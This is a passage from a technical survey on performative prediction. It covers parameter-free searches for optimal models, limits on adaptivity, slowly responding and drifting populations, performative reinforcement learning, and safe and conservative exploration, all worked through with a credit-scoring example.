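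Anagnostides and colleagues study a related problem, strategic classification, in which a jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people, and each person can then look like someone else at a cost. Earlier work had shown that finding the best rule is NP-hard even when the jury knows everyone's costs. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a rule that can't be improved by changing one label is PLS-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as a large family of local search problems with no known fast algorithm. They build a population from a weighted graph so that changing one label to improve the rule corresponds to moving one vertex to improve a cut.

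They also show that finding one stable model can take a number of deployments that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This result applies when feedback is slightly too strong for retraining to be sure of converging and each deployment reveals only which model would best fit the resulting data. Farina and Perdomo avoid this exponential growth by choosing at random among several models. Randomising doesn't help with the optimum, because the risk of a mixture is the average of its models' risks and so can't be lower than the lowest of them.

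### A tree search that doesn't use ε

Phased elimination needs to know ε. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions*, present a search that doesn't use ε or L_z. In the version with exact feedback, each deployment reveals the whole distribution D(θ). With D parameters and a budget of T deployments, the search proceeds as follows:

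1. Treat the whole parameter space as one cell and deploy any model in it.
2. Split the cell in half along every parameter, which gives 2^D smaller cells.
3. In each new cell, find the model with the lowest loss on the data from the parent cell's model, and deploy it.
4. At depth h, take the h_max/h cells (rounded down) whose deployed models have the lowest risk, and split them in the same way. Here h_max is T divided by 2^D(1 + ½ + … + 1/T), rounded down.
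5. After depth h_max, keep the best model deployed so far.

In the score example with a budget of 30, h_max is 3. Suppose the agency starts with a score of 0.5, where 42.5% of borrowers repay. On those data, the best score is 0.425 in the lower half of the range and 0.5 in the upper half. The agency deploys both scores and splits both halves. At each of the next two depths, it splits only the most promising cell. After 11 deployments, it ends with a score of 0.625 and an excess risk of 0.00016.

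When the agency uses data from the parent cell's model to estimate the risk of a model in the new cell, the estimate is off by at most εL_z times the distance between the two models. The model it deploys is therefore nearly as good as the best one in its cell, and the possible error halves at each depth. The agency doesn't need to calculate this error, because it ranks cells by the risks it has measured. It will drop the cell that contains the optimum only if many other cells also look nearly optimal.

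### What the search guarantees

Park and colleagues measure difficulty by the near-optimality dimension d, which counts the cells at each depth that contain a nearly optimal model. It is closely related to the zooming dimension. Up to logarithms, they bound the excess risk of the model that the search returns as follows:

| Feedback | Final-model gap |
|---|---|
| Exact, d = 0 | εL_z · 2^(−cT), for some c > 0 |
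| Exact, d > 0 | εL_z · T^(−1/d) |
| Samples, high noise | T^(−1/2) + (εL_z)^(d/(d+2)) · T^(−1/(d+2)) |

The fast exponential rate holds only when the risk rises steeply around the optimum compared with εL_z. The score example doesn't meet this condition. Its near-optimality dimension is 1, partly because Park and colleagues set a free constant in the definition to 1.

When feedback comes from samples, the search deploys each model several times. It tries a few cells with many repetitions and more cells with fewer, then retests the most promising models. The bounds for exact feedback mostly carry over if sampling noise is low enough. In the score example with 10,000 rounds and 95% confidence, noise that low would require more than 260,000 borrowers per round. For any fixed number of people per round, the high-noise bound applies once T is large. It has the same rate as the bound that Jagadeesan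 and colleagues prove for the last model of their algorithm, so not knowing ε adds little regret here.

The budget rule is very cautious. In the score example with 10,000 rounds, h_max is only 12, and the search uses at most 266 deployments. Its last step gives each finalist 12 deployments. With one borrower per round, the standard error of a finalist's loss is about 0.07, nearly as large as the excess risk of the worst score in the range, which is 0.09. With more parameters, the budget is too small because every split needs 2^D deployments. With 17 parameters, h_max doesn't reach 1 until the budget is about 216 million.

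### The experiments

Park and colleagues tested the search on two standard test functions with many local minima, the Ackley function A and the Rastrigin function R. The models have two parameters, each between −5.12 and 5.12. In the first test, the loss is A(θ) + z, where z is random with mean R(θ). The second test swaps A and R, so the performative risk is A(θ) + R(θ) in both.

They compared the search with phased elimination, which they ran on 3,025 candidate models, and with tree searches that use only measured losses. With samples, each deployment gave ten data points. They report the lowest total regret for their own search in every test, though they show the totals only in graphs. They give the running times as numbers:

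| Test | Phased elimination | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Exact feedback, loss A(θ) + z | 73,691 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| Exact feedback, loss R(θ) + z | 3,737 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Samples, loss A(θ) + z | 73,112 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Samples, loss R(θ) + z | 3,999 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

The saving in computing time is large, but the regret comparison is less informative. Both functions have their minimum at (0, 0). In the first test, the loss of any model θ′ on data from θ is A(θ′) plus a number that doesn't depend on θ′. So (0, 0) has the lowest loss on any data, and it is also the true optimum. The tree search should deploy it at the first split, as would an agency that retrained once. The same is true of the second test, so neither test shows how the search performs when the stable and optimal models differ.

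The settings also put phased elimination at a disadvantage. The loss changes by exactly 1 per unit change in z, so L_z is 1. Park and colleagues instead set both L_z and ε to the steepest slope of the function that determines the mean of z. This slope is about 100 for the Rastrigin function, so the algorithm's allowance for the population's response was about 100 times too large. That would make it much slower to rule out models, which may help explain why phased elimination took almost 20 times as long in the first test as in the second.

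### Why the guarantee doesn't cover total regret

Despite the paper's title, its theorems bound only the final-model gap, as Park and colleagues say. They report total regret only in the experiments.

The agency could still limit its total regret by stopping the search early and keeping the resulting model. If the near-optimality dimension is 1, the best time to stop is after about T^(3/4) rounds, and the regret then grows as T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. If ε is known, phased elimination achieves regret that grows as T^(2/3).

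Better algorithms can narrow this difference, but they can't match phased elimination for every ε at once. Suppose half of borrowers default under every score, and the agency also pays a known fee of Δ/2 per borrower for any score below one half. If people don't react, every score above one half is optimal, and testing a lower score wastes Δ/2. If people do react with sensitivity ε, a dip of depth Δ may be hidden among the lower scores, and finding it would save Δ/2 per round. Checking everywhere it could be adds ε/Δ² to total regret, up to a constant.

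Let B be the most regret the agency is willing to have if people don't react. It then can't afford to check for dips shallower than about √(ε/B). If there is one, its regret is of order

T√(ε/B).

For a million rounds and ε = 0.25, this gives the following trade-off, ignoring constants:

| Regret allowed if people don't react | Regret if they do |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 16,000 |
| 6,300 | 6,300 |

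An agency that knew ε could keep its regret to about 1,000 if people didn't react and 6,300 if they did. Without knowing ε, it has to give up one of these. Retraining is the extreme case, since its regret is low if people don't react but can grow in proportion to T if they do.

*Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits* (Locatelli and Carpentier, 2018) proved the general result that this example illustrates. It considered risks that change by at most L·d^α within a distance d of the optimum, where a lower α allows sharper changes. No strategy can achieve the best possible total regret for every α without knowing α. *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits* (Hadiji, 2019) extended the bound to an unknown L. If a strategy's regret is at most B on all risks with a small Lipschitz constant, its regret on risks with a larger constant L is at least T√(L/B)/1,024, within certain limits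 on the constants. Dividing by 1,024 makes the guaranteed minimum tiny in the table above, so the theorem is more useful for judging how fast regret grows than how large it is.

Hadiji also found an algorithm that matches this trade-off, up to logarithms, for any B of at least √T. It works in phases that double in length while the number of candidate models halves. In each phase it can also deploy a model drawn at random from those it used in an earlier phase, so it can always do about as well as before. If the agency sets B to √T, its regret with one parameter grows as T^(3/4). The algorithm uses only measured losses, so its bound depends on how quickly the whole risk changes and doesn't improve when people react weakly.

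This obstacle doesn't affect the final-model gap, because testing bad models takes time but doesn't add to the gap. Hadiji describes a simple method that runs separate searches on grids of 2, 4, 8 and more models, tests the winner of each, and keeps the best. Not knowing α or L worsens the guarantee by only logarithmic factors. This is why Park and colleagues can do without ε in their theorems and still match the rate for a known ε.

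*Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (2019) proves a similar impossibility result for decisions that can depend on information about each person. *Active Bipartite Ranking with Smooth Posterior Distributions* (2026) still cites the original theorem as the current state of knowledge on total regret.

### Estimating ε first

Locatelli and Carpentier show that a strategy can adapt fully if it has certain extra information, such as the lowest achievable risk. In the fee example, the agency would then know whether there was a dip to look for.

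Another option is to assume that the risk curve has no sharp bends and to estimate its steepness. Bubeck and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Divide the range of each parameter into equal parts, and try random models in every resulting cell.
2. Estimate L from the largest difference in average loss between neighbouring cells, and add a margin for sampling error.
3. Use the estimate to choose the spacing of a grid, and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on it for the remaining rounds.

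If M bounds the second derivatives of the risk, the regret eventually matches the best rate for a known L. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the small, steep-sided dips that made the problem hard have very large second derivatives, so the bound rules them out.

The guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. With one parameter, the bound includes a term of (8M/L + 1)^4.87 for one choice of settings, and other settings raise the exponent as high as 60. In the score example, M is 0.5 and L is 0.3, so even the smaller exponent gives about 420,000 rounds.

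An agency could estimate ε in the same way by comparing repayment rates at neighbouring scores. It would need a bound on how sharply the response can bend, since it could otherwise miss a jump between two tested scores. It would also need a larger margin than Bubeck and colleagues use. Their proof allows the estimate of L to be as low as one eighth of the true value, because a grid that is somewhat too coarse raises regret by only a constant factor. Phased elimination could permanently discard the best model if its estimate of ε were that far below the true value.

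## Populations that respond slowly and conditions that drift

The methods so far assume that people have fully responded to a model by the time the deployer measures its effect, and that nothing but the model changes the data. Both assumptions can fail with real borrowers, who may take months to hear about a new score and who default more often in a recession whatever the agency publishes.

### A population with memory

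Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a **transition map**, Tr(d; θ), which gives the next distribution from the current one, d, and the deployed model. In round t the deployer publishes θₜ, the population moves from dₜ₋₁ to dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ), and the loss depends on dₜ. They assume that

W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ εW₁(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖,

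with ε below 1. If the deployer keeps one model in place, any two starting populations then become more alike every round, and the data settle at a distribution that depends only on that model. The expected loss there is the model's *long-run loss*. It takes the place of performative risk, and the optimum is the model with the lowest long-run loss.

Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, study a special case that Brown and colleagues also describe:

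Tr(d; θ) = λd + (1 − λ)D(θ).

One interpretation is that a fraction 1 − λ of the population becomes aware of the current model each round. After n rounds with the same model, λⁿ of the old distribution is left.

Suppose half the remaining response arrives each round, so λ is 0.5. The agency in the score example has long published the stable score, 0.4, which has a loss of 0.42, and now switches to the optimal score, 0.6:

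| Rounds after the switch | Repayment rate | Loss of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 0.425 |
| 2 | 43.8% | 0.418 |
| 3 | 44.4% | 0.414 |
| Long run | 45.0% | 0.410 |

An agency that judged the new score after one round would go back to 0.4. It could also make the opposite mistake. If it had settled at 0.6 and tried 0.45, its loss would be 0.407 in the first round, which is better than 0.41, but 0.416 in the long run.

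Both mistakes favour scores closer to the stable one. When the deployer moves from a settled model θ to θ′ and measures the loss n rounds later, it gets

λⁿ · DPR(θ, θ′) + (1 − λⁿ) · PR(θ′).

The decoupled risk is what retraining minimises, so a hasty search is partly a form of retraining. Suppose the agency lets the population settle, tests a slightly different score for n rounds, and keeps whichever did better. Its search stops at 0.3/(0.5 + 0.25λⁿ):

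| Rounds per test | Score where the search stops | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (old records only) | 0.400 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.0036 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.0011 |
| 4 | 0.582 | 0.0001 |

### Retraining without waiting

A deployer who only wants a stable model doesn't need to wait for the population to settle between refits. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining every round converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where ε measures the response in a single round. Over many rounds the response can build up to ε/(1 − ε), and their condition is the usual one, εβ/γ < 1, with this long-run sensitivity in place of ε. In their example of a failure, the outcome moves each round from d to 1 + εd + εθ, and retraining diverges when ε is above one half. At ε = 0.6, the long-run outcome rises by 1.5 for every unit increase in the prediction θ, so waiting between refits wouldn't prevent the divergence.

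They compare this with *delayed* retraining, which holds each model until the population has nearly settled. In the score example with λ = 0.5, refitting every round cuts the distance from 0.4 to a hundredth of that value in 10 rounds. Refitting every third round takes 15 rounds but only five refits. Their simulation used three copies of the credit records of 18,357 people, with each copy reacting to a model of a different age. Refitting every round always converged sooner there too, but delayed retraining needed fewer refits in two of the three settings. Over the first ten rounds, the group that reacted fastest received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest group when the model was refitted every round, and 2.09% more under delayed retraining. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Brown and colleagues also simulated the geometric response and found that retraining could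 cycle when people reacted strongly.

### Holding each model until people have responded

To find the optimum, Ray and colleagues add a pause to the one-deployment gradient method described earlier. The deployer keeps each perturbed model in place for an *epoch* of n rounds and only then measures its loss. The pause must last roughly log(1/tolerance)/log(1/λ) rounds, so halving the tolerated error adds one round when λ is 0.5.

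If the long-run risk is strongly convex and smooth, the squared distance from the optimum falls to a target s after about d²/s² rounds, or about 1/s if the deployer knows how the data shift and can therefore compute gradients. Up to logarithms, these rates are the same as for a population that responds at once. The theorems are stated for the final model, but the bound holds after every epoch, and summing it over T epochs gives a regret of order d√T, up to logarithms. This assumes that the optimum lies inside the permitted range and leaves out the losses during each transition.

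Their main simulation uses data from SFpark, a San Francisco pilot that changed parking prices about every eight weeks to keep 60–80% of spaces occupied. For one block, they estimate that raising the price by a dollar an hour lowers long-run occupancy by about 16 percentage points, and that λ is 0.959 per week. At that rate, 28% of the response occurs within eight weeks and 95% within 72 weeks. The simulated methods held each price for eight weeks or less, which is too short for the population to settle, but still came close to the target of 70% occupancy, at lower prices than SFpark charged.

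The result provides little evidence about the danger of judging too early, because the loss is the squared distance from 70% occupancy plus a tiny penalty on price changes. Measuring too early makes the price seem less effective than it is, but a price that brings occupancy to 70% still looks best. In the score example, the loss is also lower when a score matches the current repayment rate, so measuring early changes which score looks best.

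### What the waiting adds to regret

Waiting adds to regret partly through the loss during each transition. When the agency moves from 0.4 to 0.6, the excess loss from borrowers who haven't yet responded adds up to 0.03λ/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.5 this is 0.03, and by the third round the agency's total loss is lower than if it had never switched. With the parking estimate of λ = 0.959 it is 0.70. The optimal score would then have a higher weekly loss than the stable one for 26 weeks, and the agency's total loss would be higher than if it had never switched until about week 66.

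A deployer that uses only the last round of each block of n rounds also gets fewer tests, T/n instead of T. An algorithm whose regret grows as T^(2/3) when people respond at once then has regret of about n^(1/3) · T^(2/3), plus the transition losses. Waiting until 99% of the response has arrived takes seven rounds with λ = 0.5, which roughly doubles the regret. With λ = 0.959 it takes 110 weekly rounds, which multiplies the regret by almost five. The exponent on T is still 2/3, but in the second case an agency could test fewer than five scores in ten years.

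Extrapolation can shorten the wait. In the score example, repayment goes from 40% to 42.5% and then to 43.75%. The second gain is half the first, so an agency that knew the response was geometric could calculate that repayment would settle at 45%. But with 1,000 borrowers per round, each rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than the second gain. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) presents a gradient method for populations that adapt gradually. The method's guarantees require the data to follow a distribution of known form.

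Brown and colleagues remark that regret has no clear interpretation when the population adapts to the deployer. Policy regret does, because its benchmark includes the time people need to adapt to a new model. Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022), in *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory*, bound policy regret for geometric responses to a linear shift. In their setting, the loss function can change every round, and the deployer sees it only afterwards. Their algorithm refits to all past losses with a penalty that keeps successive models close together, so the population never lags far behind the current model.

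Kumar and colleagues' bound grows as √T and as 1/√(1 − λ), and the second factor is about five for the parking estimate. The bound is also proportional to the strength of the response, so as printed it implies zero regret when people don't react. That can't be right, because changing losses cause regret of order √T even for a fixed population. Including the model's direct effect on the loss changes the response factor to one plus the strength of the response and leaves the dependence on T and λ unchanged. The theorem assumes that the deployer already knows λ and how the data shift, so it doesn't cover the regret from exploring to learn them. Kumar and colleagues leave that case open.

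### Conditions that change on their own

On another parking block, Ray and colleagues' data seemed to show that higher prices attracted more cars. More likely, something else raised demand while the price was going up. Lee and Zrnic model such outside changes by mixing two populations:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

A share 1 − αₜ of the data responds immediately to the model. The rest comes from Pₜ, which can change every round but doesn't depend on the model.

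The stable and optimal models now move too, so Lee and Zrnic use *dynamic regret*, in which the benchmark can be a different model each round. **Performative optimality regret** sums the deployed model's excess risk over each round's optimal model. **Performative stability regret** uses each round's stable model instead. Both depend on the **path length**, the total distance the benchmark model moves.

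Suppose half of the borrowers ignore the score, and their repayment rate varies between 20% and 40%. The optimal score then varies between 0.333 and 0.467. Over 1,000 rounds, the path length is 0.13 if the rate climbs steadily, but about 133 if it jumps back and forth every round.

Retraining works well for the steady climb but badly for the jumps. An agency that retrains always fits the previous round, so it publishes 0.30 when the optimal score is 0.467, and 0.39 when the optimal score is 0.333. Its average excess risk is 0.0059, compared with only 0.0017 for an agency that ignored the data and published 0.4 every time.

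Lee and Zrnic prove that the stability regret of retraining is at most

L/(1 − κ) · (initial distance from the stable model + path length), with κ = (1 − α_min)εβ/γ,

where L is the steepest slope of the risk, α_min is the smallest αₜ, and κ must be below 1. Each refit multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most κ, and then the stable model moves. Adding up these distances gives the bound. Gradient descent on the full data has a similar guarantee. For gradient descent with one person per deployment, the bound is sublinear only if the stable model's movements shrink faster than 1/t, and Lee and Zrnic don't know whether this is a real limitation.

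Low stability regret doesn't imply low total regret. In the original score example, the stability regret of retraining includes only its early errors, not the 0.01 per round it loses by staying at 0.4. An agency that always publishes 0.6 has a stability regret of −0.01 per round.

### Easier to optimise but harder to track

A larger independent share helps in one way and hurts in another. If a share α of borrowers ignores the score and their repayment rate can change by 20 percentage points, the score example gives:

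| Share that ignores the score | Factor by which a refit shrinks the distance | Curvature of the risk | Movement of the optimal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Feedback bends the risk curve downward, so the curve becomes more convex when fewer people react. But outside changes then affect more of the data, and the optimum moves further, though not always. For example, with a feedback coefficient of 0.6, the optimal score moves by 0.25 when half the borrowers ignore it, but by only 0.20 when all of them do. In the first case, the risk curve is so flat that a small change in conditions moves its minimum a long way.

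To follow the optimum, Lee and Zrnic use the perturbed deployments described earlier, and they count the regret of the perturbed models themselves. With Δₜ for the distance the optimum moves after round t, and P for the sum of these distances, the bounds are:

| Method | Convex risk | Strongly convex risk |
|---|---|---|
| One deployment, one person's loss | √d · T^(3/4) · (1 + P) | d^(2/3) · T^(2/3) · (log T)^(1/3) + Σ tΔₜ |
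| Two deployments, exact risks | d√T · (1 + P) | d² log T + Σ tΔₜ |

The factor t in the last column means that later movements of the optimum add more regret. The method for strongly convex risks takes smaller and smaller steps, so if the optimum moves in round 5,000, the method needs thousands of rounds to catch up.

The one-deployment bound for convex risks is sublinear only if P grows more slowly than T^(1/4). A deployer who knows roughly how large P will be can get a better bound from the same proof by using larger steps and perturbations, which reduce the factor 1 + P to its fourth root. With two deployments, larger steps reduce it to its square root. In both cases, regret is sublinear whenever P is. If the optimum jumps unpredictably every round, no method can follow it, and dynamic regret grows linearly. A fixed benchmark is then more informative.

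Drift is also a reason to test two models at the same time. Suppose the agency measures a loss of 0.42 for a score of 0.4 and then switches to 0.6, just as a downturn lowers everyone's repayment rate by three points. It measures a loss of 0.428 and wrongly rejects 0.6, the better score. If it had given each score to half of the borrowers during the downturn, it would have measured a loss of 0.432 for 0.4 and 0.428 for 0.6.

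None of these bounds covers a population that both responds slowly and drifts. A deployer would have to keep each model in place long enough for people to respond, and the optimum might move in the meantime. For the parking block, 72 weeks includes more than a full cycle of seasons.

### The credit-scoring simulation

Lee and Zrnic test the retraining methods on a credit data set of 30,000 people, using a model with 17 parameters. They fit a normal distribution to 1,500 of the records and draw simulated borrowers from it. Borrowers who react to the model shift their features by 0.1 times the model's weights, but can't change their age or marital status. The independent borrowers' features have the same spread but a different average, which either changes at random every round or stays fixed.

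The share of independent borrowers starts at 100% and then stays there or falls at various speeds. When their average changes at random, regret is lowest if the share falls quickly and grows linearly if it stays at 100%. When their average is fixed, the order reverses and a share of 100% gives the lowest regret, although the difference is small for the gradient methods. The theoretical bounds rank these schedules correctly, but measured regret grows slightly more slowly than the bounds predict.

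All of this concerns stability regret. Lee and Zrnic report no experiment on optimality regret or on the perturbed deployments, so the simulation shows how well retraining follows the stable model as it changes, but not how much worse that model is than the optimum.

### Decisions over many steps

When people respond slowly, the best fixed model may not be the best strategy. Suppose the share of customers who buy from a shop this week is one minus last week's price. The best fixed price is 0.5, which brings in 0.25 per customer each week. Alternating between 0 and 1 brings in 0.5 on average, because after each week at a price of 0, every customer buys the next week at a price of 1.

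Reinforcement learning studies strategies of this kind. Its standard model, the *Markov decision process*, has a state that changes with each action and gives a reward at each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stateful performative prediction fits this model if the current data distribution is the state and deploying a model is the action. They still expect specialised methods to be more efficient, because the deployer can learn from samples as well as rewards.

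In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) study settings where the policy also changes the rewards and the rules by which states change. For example, a recommender system chooses items for each user step by step, but over time its policy also changes how users behave. A stable policy is the best one for the environment it creates. Mandal and colleagues show that retraining converges to a stable policy if the deployer adds a strong enough *regularizer*, a penalty that keeps the policy from changing too sharply.

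*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends this result to problems with very many states and bounds the distance between the stable and optimal policies. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) extends it to environments that respond slowly. Its method waits between refits and reuses data from several rounds, which reduces the number of samples needed in each round.

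Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the first method that provably reaches the optimal policy in polynomial time. It repeats these steps:

1. Deploy pairs of policies that differ from the current one in opposite random directions, and estimate the value of each.
2. Use the differences to estimate the slope of the value.
3. In each state, shift some probability towards the action that the slope favours, while keeping every action's probability above a fixed minimum.

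The minimum exists because the regularizer rewards randomness and its slope becomes infinite as any action's probability approaches zero. If the regularizer outweighs the environment's response, any policy where the slope is zero is optimal, so the method can't get stuck at a worse one.

That condition is very demanding. With ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, their formula requires the transition probabilities to change by less than about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per unit change in the policy, however strong the regularizer is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In their simulation, the method reached a higher value than retraining, with or without the regularizer's contribution.

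To get within g of the optimal value, the method needs on the order of 1/g⁴ policy evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. Each evaluation has to be accurate to about g², which takes around 1/g⁴ episodes if the deployer averages noisy rewards. The total is of order 1/g⁸, so halving g takes about 256 times as many episodes.

None of these papers on performative reinforcement learning bounds total regret. Chen and Huang's guarantee covers the policy the method returns, but not the rewards lost on the perturbed policies. If a deployer searched for about T^(8/9) of its T episodes and then kept the resulting policy, its regret against the best policy for the regularized reward would also grow as T^(8/9), up to logarithmic factors, under the same conditions.

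## The harm done by exploring

Every search method described so far deploys some bad models on real people to learn from them. This can lower total regret only if enough people come afterwards to benefit. Those who benefit are usually not the people who received the bad models.

### When exploring pays for itself

The two-stage method of Miller and colleagues tests scores of 0 and 1 and fits a straight line to the repayment rates. This is an *explore-then-commit* method, meaning that after the test, everyone else gets the score that looks best. Suppose the agency gives each of the two test scores to m borrowers.

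Each borrower with a score of 0 adds 0.09 to total regret and each borrower with a score of 1 adds 0.04, so the test adds 0.13m. The agency then chooses the score a/(1 − 2b), where a is the repayment rate it measured at 0 and b is the difference between the two measured rates. If the measured rate at 1 is one percentage point too high, the chosen score is about 0.024 too high. The same error at 0 makes it about 0.004 too low. The measured rates have variances of 0.2475/m and 0.21/m, so the variance of the chosen score is about

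2.4² × 0.2475/m + 0.4² × 0.21/m ≈ 1.46/m.

Excess risk is a quarter of the squared distance from 0.6, so each later borrower adds about 0.365/m. With T borrowers in all,

regret ≈ 0.13m + 0.365T/m.

This is lowest when m is about 1.7√T, and the total is then about 0.44√T. Keeping the stable score of 0.4 costs 0.01T, so exploring is better only with more than roughly 1,900 borrowers. (The approximation is rough for test groups this small, and the true threshold is slightly higher.)

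The agency can't calculate this threshold in advance, because it depends on how much worse the stable score is than the best one. If the agency's loss left out the charge for defaults, the stable score's loss would be only 0.000625 per borrower above the optimum, and the agency would need about 200,000 borrowers to make up the loss from testing scores of 0 and 1.

A better test becomes worthwhile with fewer borrowers. An agency that has long published a score of 0.4 already knows that 40% of borrowers repay at that score, so it needs only one more point on the line. If it tests only a score of 1, its regret is about 0.27√T, and the test's benefit exceeds its harm after roughly 700 borrowers.

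| Borrowers in all | Regret from keeping 0.4 | Regret from testing 0 and 1 | Regret from testing 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 43 | 26 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 137 | 83 |

### Who pays for the test

With 10,000 borrowers, the test with both scores divides them as follows:

| Group | Borrowers | Repayment rate (40% under the stable score) | Risk (0.42 under the stable score) |
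|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 168 | 30% | 0.50 |
| Score 1 | 168 | 55% | 0.45 |
| Everyone later | 9,664 | about 45% | about 0.412 |

In the first group, about 17 people who would have repaid under the stable score default instead. Later, about 480 people who would otherwise have defaulted repay their loans. Someone who borrows only once, during the test, does not benefit from this improvement.

The group with a score of 1 also adds to the agency's regret, because a score of 1 is a poor prediction of its 55% repayment rate and so raises the risk. But about 25 more of its members repay than would have under the stable score. Regret measures the deployer's loss, which can rise while the people affected do better. If the aim were to minimize defaults, the best score would be 1, not 0.6.

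### A limit on every deployed model

*Safe exploration* adds the condition that no deployed model may be too bad, even during the search. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presented an algorithm for this called SafeOpt. One application was choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could hurt the patient. SafeOpt starts from at least one choice known to be safe and tries others only once it can show that they are safe too. Among the safe choices, it tries the most uncertain one that might be the best or help show that further choices are safe.

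Suppose the agency requires every deployed score to have a risk of at most 0.43, and it knows exactly how borrowers respond to a score of 0.4. On those borrowers, a score θ′ has a loss of 0.42 + ½(θ′ − 0.4)². The performative confidence bounds add 0.25|θ′ − 0.4| to cover how borrowers might respond to θ′. The sum is within the limit only for scores between 0.363 and 0.437, although the true risk is within the limit for every score from 0.317 to 0.883.

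The agency can extend this range step by step. If it deploys 0.437 and observes the response, it can show that scores up to 0.482 are safe. Further deployments raise this limit to 0.531, 0.581 and 0.630, so the agency reaches 0.6 on its fifth move. None of these five scores has a higher risk than the stable score. SafeOpt itself uses only measured results and a bound on how fast they can change. With a Lipschitz constant of 1.25, it would at first allow only scores from 0.392 to 0.408 and take 16 moves to reach 0.6.

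The steps are smaller with real data because the agency must allow for sampling noise. If it allows two standard errors, it needs about 1,500 borrowers just to confirm that 0.4 is safe. With 10,000 borrowers at each score and roughly accurate estimates, it reaches 0.6 on its seventh move.

All of this depends on knowing how strongly people react. If ε were 0.25 but an agency believed it was 0.05, the agency would conclude that every score from 0.3 to 0.5 was safe, when 0.3 has a risk of 0.4325. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises SafeOpt because its safety depends on a Lipschitz constant that is typically unknown. It also notes that SafeOpt expands the safe range in every direction, including ones already known to be worse. In the score example, such an algorithm would keep testing scores below 0.4 after it was clear that higher ones were better.

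### Why a stable model is hard to leave

The limit of 0.43 gives the agency 0.01 of slack. If the agency promised never to risk doing worse than it does now, the limit would be 0.42, and the bounds would allow only a score of 0.4.

The same is true of every stable model. By definition, no other model does better on the data that a stable model produces. Allowing for people's response then raises the upper bound on every other model's risk above the stable model's own risk. So a deployer who has only these data and bounds, and who insists on doing no worse than the stable model, can never replace it, even if it is the worst model available.

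Sui and colleagues acknowledge a more general version of this problem. A safe algorithm can't cross a wide band of risky choices to reach a better one beyond it, so they compare SafeOpt with the best choice it can reach safely, not the best choice overall. If an algorithm can't safely reach the performative optimum, its total regret grows in proportion to time. Their guarantee covers only the final choice and the safety of the choices along the way, and it assumes that past decisions don't affect later results.

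Regret can still be low under stronger assumptions. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, study problems where the expected reward is linear in the choice and must stay above a threshold at every stage. Their algorithm mixes exploratory choices with known safe ones and has regret of order √T log T. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) proves a similar rate for other kinds of reward, but assumes a positive safety gap, meaning the known safe policy is strictly within the limit. For an agency at 0.4 with a limit of 0.42, the gap is zero.

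Safe tests need many borrowers even when the agency knows that the response is linear. If it tests only 0.363 and 0.437, the repayment rates differ by less than two percentage points. The agency then needs about 190 times as many borrowers to measure the slope as precisely as it would by testing 0 and 1.

### A limit on the running total

*Conservative* exploration limits the total loss so far instead of the loss from each model. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its website but must keep its total revenue, at every point, to at least 90% of what the current version would have earned. Each round with the current version adds to a budget that the company can spend on experiments.

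Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows:

1. Choose the option that an ordinary optimistic bandit algorithm would try next.
2. Calculate the lowest plausible value of the budget if the company tries it.
3. If that value is at least zero, try the option. Otherwise use the current version for another round.

Suppose the agency requires its average loss to stay at or below 0.43 at all times. Each borrower with the stable score adds 0.01 to the budget, each with a score of 0 uses 0.07, and each with a score of 1 uses 0.02. The agency must give the stable score to about 1,500 borrowers before it can test scores of 0 and 1 on 168 borrowers each. With 10,000 borrowers, this raises its total regret from about 43 to about 55.

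Under this rule, 168 people still have a risk of 0.50. Earlier borrowers gained nothing that could make up for this, because the "budget" is only the difference between their losses and what the agency would tolerate. The total constraint violation in Yan and Cao's work has the same weakness.

With 70,000 borrowers, the three approaches to exploration compare as follows:

| Approach | Total regret | Highest risk for any borrower |
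|---|---|---|
| Keep 0.4 | 700 | 0.42 |
| Test 0 and 1 without a limit | 115 | 0.50 |
| Test 0 and 1 with average loss at most 0.43 | 150 | 0.50 |
| Move up in safe steps, 10,000 borrowers each | 290 | 0.42 |

The limit on average loss adds about 35 to regret, and the limit on each score adds about 175. Part of the 175 arises because the agency that moves in steps knows only the sensitivity, not that the response is linear.

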